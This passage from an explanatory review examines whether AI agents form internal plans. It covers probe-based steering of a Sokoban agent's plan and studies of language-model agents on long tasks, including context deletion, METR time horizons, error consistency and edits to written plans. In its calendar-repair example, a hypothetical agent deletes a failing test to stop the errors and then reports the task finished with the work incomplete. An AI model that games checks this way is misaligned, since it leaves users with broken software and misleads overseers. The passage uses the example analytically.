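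The agent also seemed to revise its plans. In one example, it first planned an impossible direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed the target it planned to push a box to. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, which is the hardest part of their definition to test. Their evidence is a set of examples, which they call suggestive.

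### Overwriting a plan

To test whether the arrows control the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's state:

g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of 32 numbers at that square and w is the vector. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route. They repeated the "never" vectors at every step, but stopped adding the arrow once the agent had followed it.

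The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate in 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five sets of vectors. The control used random vectors of similar size.

| Route changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
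| Path of a box | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In their examples, the probes then showed new arrows along the long route, and the agent followed them. This is better evidence of a plan than a change in the next move alone would be.

The random vectors also worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. Apparently, disturbing the agent's state on the short route is sometimes enough to make it go the other way. The clearest result came from the third layer, where the probes' vectors for a box's path succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones.

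### More time to think

If the agent improves its plan with each tick, extra ticks should help. In 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 additional ticks. The probes' predictions of its later actions became steadily more accurate over those ticks. This result alone shows only that the plan came to match what the agent eventually did, so the agent could still have settled on a bad plan.

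Agents of this kind solve more levels when they have extra time to compute before moving. The researchers measured this benefit at intervals during the first 50 million moves of training, and it appeared reliably only once the probes could read the agent's intended moves well. The two changes could have happened together for some other reason, but we would expect this link if the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

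They also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Building a global plan from local operations

The agent's plan can cover the whole grid, but the network may build it mostly through local steps. The network's main operation is a convolution, which updates every square by the same rule, using the numbers for that square and the eight around it.

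A simplified example shows how such an operation could find a route. Suppose that five squares lie in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. To reach the target, the agent has to push the box to the right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two rules are enough to draw the arrows:

- If a square holds the box, or the square to its left has an arrow pointing right, draw an arrow pointing right.
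- If the square to the right is the target, or already has an arrow pointing right, draw an arrow pointing right.

In the first round, the box produces an arrow on square 1 and the target produces one on square 4. In the second round, these spread to squares 2 and 3, which completes the path. Each rule uses only neighbouring squares, yet together they produce a path across the whole row. With only the first rule, completing the path would take four rounds. A working version would also need rules for turning corners, removing arrows that lead into walls, and choosing between competing paths.

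Bush and colleagues watched paths grow in much this way, although they inferred the method from the arrows, not from the network's individual parameters. If they are right, the agent both follows local rules and has a global plan. The rules describe how the network updates its state, and the plan is what that state represents and how the agent uses it.

The Sokoban agent also differs from the simulated termites. The termites' local rules produce the tunnels directly, and no termite needs a representation of the finished mound. The agent's local rules first produce a representation of moves it has not yet made. The agent can revise that representation before acting, and changing the representation changes the route. OthelloGPT is in between, since its local rules build a representation of the whole board that affects its predictions but contains no future moves.

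A language model whose parts follow simple rules could therefore still have a plan. To find out, researchers would have to test whether those rules produce a state that represents a later outcome and influences the steps towards it.

### What differs from language

Ma and Rui cite the Othello and chess results as a reason to look for similar mechanisms in language models. Jenner and colleagues more cautiously call their result an existence proof and warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

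An important difference between these systems is how they were trained. The Sokoban agent learned from the results of its own actions, so a bad early push could prevent a later reward. Leela learned to match the moves favoured by an earlier engine's search, so its training examples already contained the results of looking ahead. A language model ordinarily learns from fixed text, which its own choices can't affect. Language models that also learn from rewards are closer to the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues compare the way the agent revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself, though R1 does so in its written reasoning.

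Because the Sokoban agent is recurrent, it can keep updating the same plan for as long as it stands still, whereas a standard transformer has only a fixed number of layers for each token. A fixed number of layers is enough for some look-ahead in Leela, though perhaps not much beyond seven moves.

Games also make goals much easier to find. The targets are visible on a Sokoban board, so Bush and colleagues could decide in advance which facts a plan should contain and use the finished game to label every square. A request for a story doesn't specify an ending, so researchers have to guess what form the model's goal might take before they can train a probe to detect it.

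## Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Like the Sokoban agent, it usually has a stated goal, but it works towards that goal by writing. The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes one action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. In a common version called ReAct, the model also writes a short passage of reasoning before each action.

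Only the record and the agent's surroundings, such as the files it has edited, carry over from one step to the next. The model can reuse hidden states from earlier steps, but it computed those from the record too. A plan can therefore last for a whole task if the agent writes it down as a to-do list and reads it at every step. With this kind of explicit planning, the long-range order may come from the text, even if the model has no lasting internal plan.

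*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) shows how much agents depend on the record of their earlier work. The researchers deleted parts of this record while two coding agents worked. Without any of its past reasoning or tool output, Trae agent repeated one directory listing until it reached the limit in every run. Mini-SWE-agent solved 2 tasks in this condition, but 69 when it lost only a quarter of the same material after a delay. Past reasoning seems to matter less than tool output. Trae agent solved only about six fewer tasks when it lost half of its reasoning, perhaps because it could work much of it out again.

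An agent's own notes may also matter less if it can consult a full log. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), an agent that could search such a log scored 41.2% on a set of 25 games. It scored only 2.9 points lower without the tools for writing and editing notes.

### When the third step fails

Suppose a calendar program shows the wrong day to users in some time zones. An agent might fix it in six steps:

1. Find the function that calculates the date.
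2. Write a test that reproduces the fault.
3. Correct the function so that the test passes.
4. Make the same correction in the code for email reminders.
5. Run the program's existing tests.
6. Describe the change for other programmers.

At step three, the agent edits the function, but the test stops because a time-zone library is missing. A purely local agent responds to the latest error message, so it installs the library, finds that it conflicts with an older one, removes the older one, and breaks something else. Eventually it deletes the test, which stops the error messages. Nothing then prompts another action, and the agent finishes without correcting the reminders.

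An agent that plans ahead considers what the later steps need. Since the reminders need the same fix, it might write one shared function that avoids the missing library, then continue to step four.

But an agent could also finish the job with simple rules and a written list. It would work on the first unfinished item and try another approach if one failed. Like a wasp responding to the state of its funnel, it would need no internal representation of the finished repair. Deleting item 4 after step two would help identify such an agent, because it would skip the reminders, whereas an agent that works out for itself what the repair requires would still correct them.

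### What success leaves open

The May 2026 update of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The horizon refers to the human's working time, not the agent's. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

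A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A rule based on the last few words would fail at such debugging, but an agent might succeed by reading the record of earlier attempts and dealing with each new problem in turn. It might also follow a plan from its instructions or a routine it learned in training. The score depends only on the final result, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

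*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) examines agents' individual actions in tests where each action has preconditions and violating them ends the attempt. Most failed attempts ended this way, and the agents changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them. Adding a memory for reflections or a second model as a critic did not improve on ReAct. These agents often act without checking that their next step is possible, but an agent that plans badly for a goal may still represent it.

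### Consistent and varying errors

If an agent fails repeatedly, its errors may show whether something steady organises its actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance, and

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much results vary between runs. Error-incoherence ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent across runs, to 1, when all of it varies.

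On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, a run scores 1 for each test its fix passes and 0 for each it fails. If an agent passes a test in 60% of runs, its average score is 0.6, so bias² is 0.4², or 0.16, and variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is 0.40, and the error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 0.6. With a single test, this figure always equals the pass rate. A test that the agent always fails gives 0, even if the agent writes a different faulty fix each time, because the measure captures only the consistency of test results.

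Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks including software repair, questions about AI safety, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. Errors varied more on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Those tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the runs on each task at their median length. The longer half still had more varied errors, although both halves scored about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

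Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

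Local decisions could produce this pattern, because small deviations add up unless something corrects them. The researchers make this point but did not test it as an explanation. The pattern could also arise if an agent sampled a different plan at the start of each run and followed it exactly.

Consistency is weak evidence of a plan. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous writer RobertM objects that the paper's measure would count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer. A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. RobertM also accuses the paper of selectively emphasizing results where larger models were less coherent. In the comments, one of the researchers agrees that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. Another defends the link between incoherence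 and task length as extremely robust and calls the link with model size complex.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of short and long runs. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, in which case the result reflects the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than software repair, which has no list of answers, but a longer repair may also have more ways to go wrong.

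In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts at each of the mixed tasks, its error-incoherence would be only about 0.17. This is a rough estimate from pass-or-fail scores, but it suggests that variation between attempts does not always account for most of the error on long tasks.

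### Whether agents use their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

Here R_actual is the model's average score, R_random is the score from random choices, and R_able is the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. To estimate R_able, the researchers test each part separately, then simulate the whole task.

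In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement contains random error, so repeated measurements help. A random pair averages 15 cm. If the model could reach 18 cm but averages 17 cm, its score is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over a random pair.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote, correctly, that it should probably take more measurements. It then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower without taking them.

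In another task, the environment replaced the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and sometimes added irrelevant text from Wikipedia, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high. The researchers also made towers collapse during construction. Models with higher goal-directedness were generally more willing to rebuild, though the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

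Rebuilding a tower does not prove that a model has an internal plan, because the model can compare the current tower with the written instructions at every step. Smith's wasps also rebuilt their damaged funnels. The measure also depends on separating motivation from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may simply reflect a lack of ability, and combines behavioural tests with probes. Its agent coped with changes that didn't alter the task's difficulty, but irrelevant goal-like cues affected its behaviour.

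### Changing the plan

A more direct test is to edit the written plan and see what the agent does. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, did this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair. Its standard instructions have four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers kept this plan, removed it, cut or added phases, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps. They measured

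compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out. Order is the largest share of those phases whose first occurrences follow the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that writes its test before finding the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives an overall compliance of 0.91.

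Without a written plan, Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, still tended to follow the standard sequence and solved only slightly fewer problems. GPT-5 mini behaved similarly but often skipped reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it, and R1's success rate fell substantially. The written plan evidently helps determine the order of the work, but some models have also learned a routine they follow without it.

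That routine can persist even when the instructions change the order of the steps. When the researchers told the models to patch the code before reproducing the fault, Devstral-small averaged 0.75 for order in its successful runs, exactly the score an agent would get by ignoring the change and keeping the old sequence. DeepSeek-V3 often went directly to the patch, as instructed, but this matched its usual behavior.

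Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. Removing the reproduction phase led it to write malformed commands in 349 cases, and these errors may have little to do with planning.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved success in all four models. The researchers suggest that the plan otherwise loses influence as the record fills with files and error messages. They did not compare repeating the plan with repeating only the task description, so the benefit may not depend on the plan's sequence of phases.

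A scaffold can also enforce a plan by restricting which tools the model may use at each stage. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) found that storing and enforcing a plan this way helped open-source models most on long robot-navigation tasks. Success with such a scaffold is even weaker evidence of how the model organises its own actions, because the scaffold supplies part of the order.

In Liu's experiments, the plan came from the instructions. Other researchers have altered text that an agent normally writes for itself. In *ReflAct* (2025), they replaced or removed the thought that Llama 3.1 8B writes before each action in simulated household tasks. They measured the uncertainty of its next action as entropy,

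H = −Σ p(action) × log p(action).

The average entropy of the agent's next action was 1.23 without a written thought and 0.30 with one, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 3.4 and 1.3 actions, respectively. A written thought can therefore narrow the next choice considerably, but this measurement does not show whether it organises a longer sequence of actions.

Such text may change a model's actions without improving them. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before controlling a robot. Removing the reasoning changed its actions in 18.6% of cases, and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2%. The robot succeeded 91% of the time without reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 89% with correct reasoning. The content of the reasoning did not detectably help the robot reach its goal, though the test could have missed a difference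 of up to about 10 percentage points.

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) examines a longer plan that the agent writes itself. The researchers replayed the same task record with and without the plan and compared the hidden states, but they did not measure how the agent would have acted without the plan. The replay also kept the agent's later reasoning, which may have repeated parts of the plan. In none of these experiments did researchers change an agent's own multi-step plan, as in the example of deleting item 4 from the calendar repair, and then track the agent's actions through the rest of the task.
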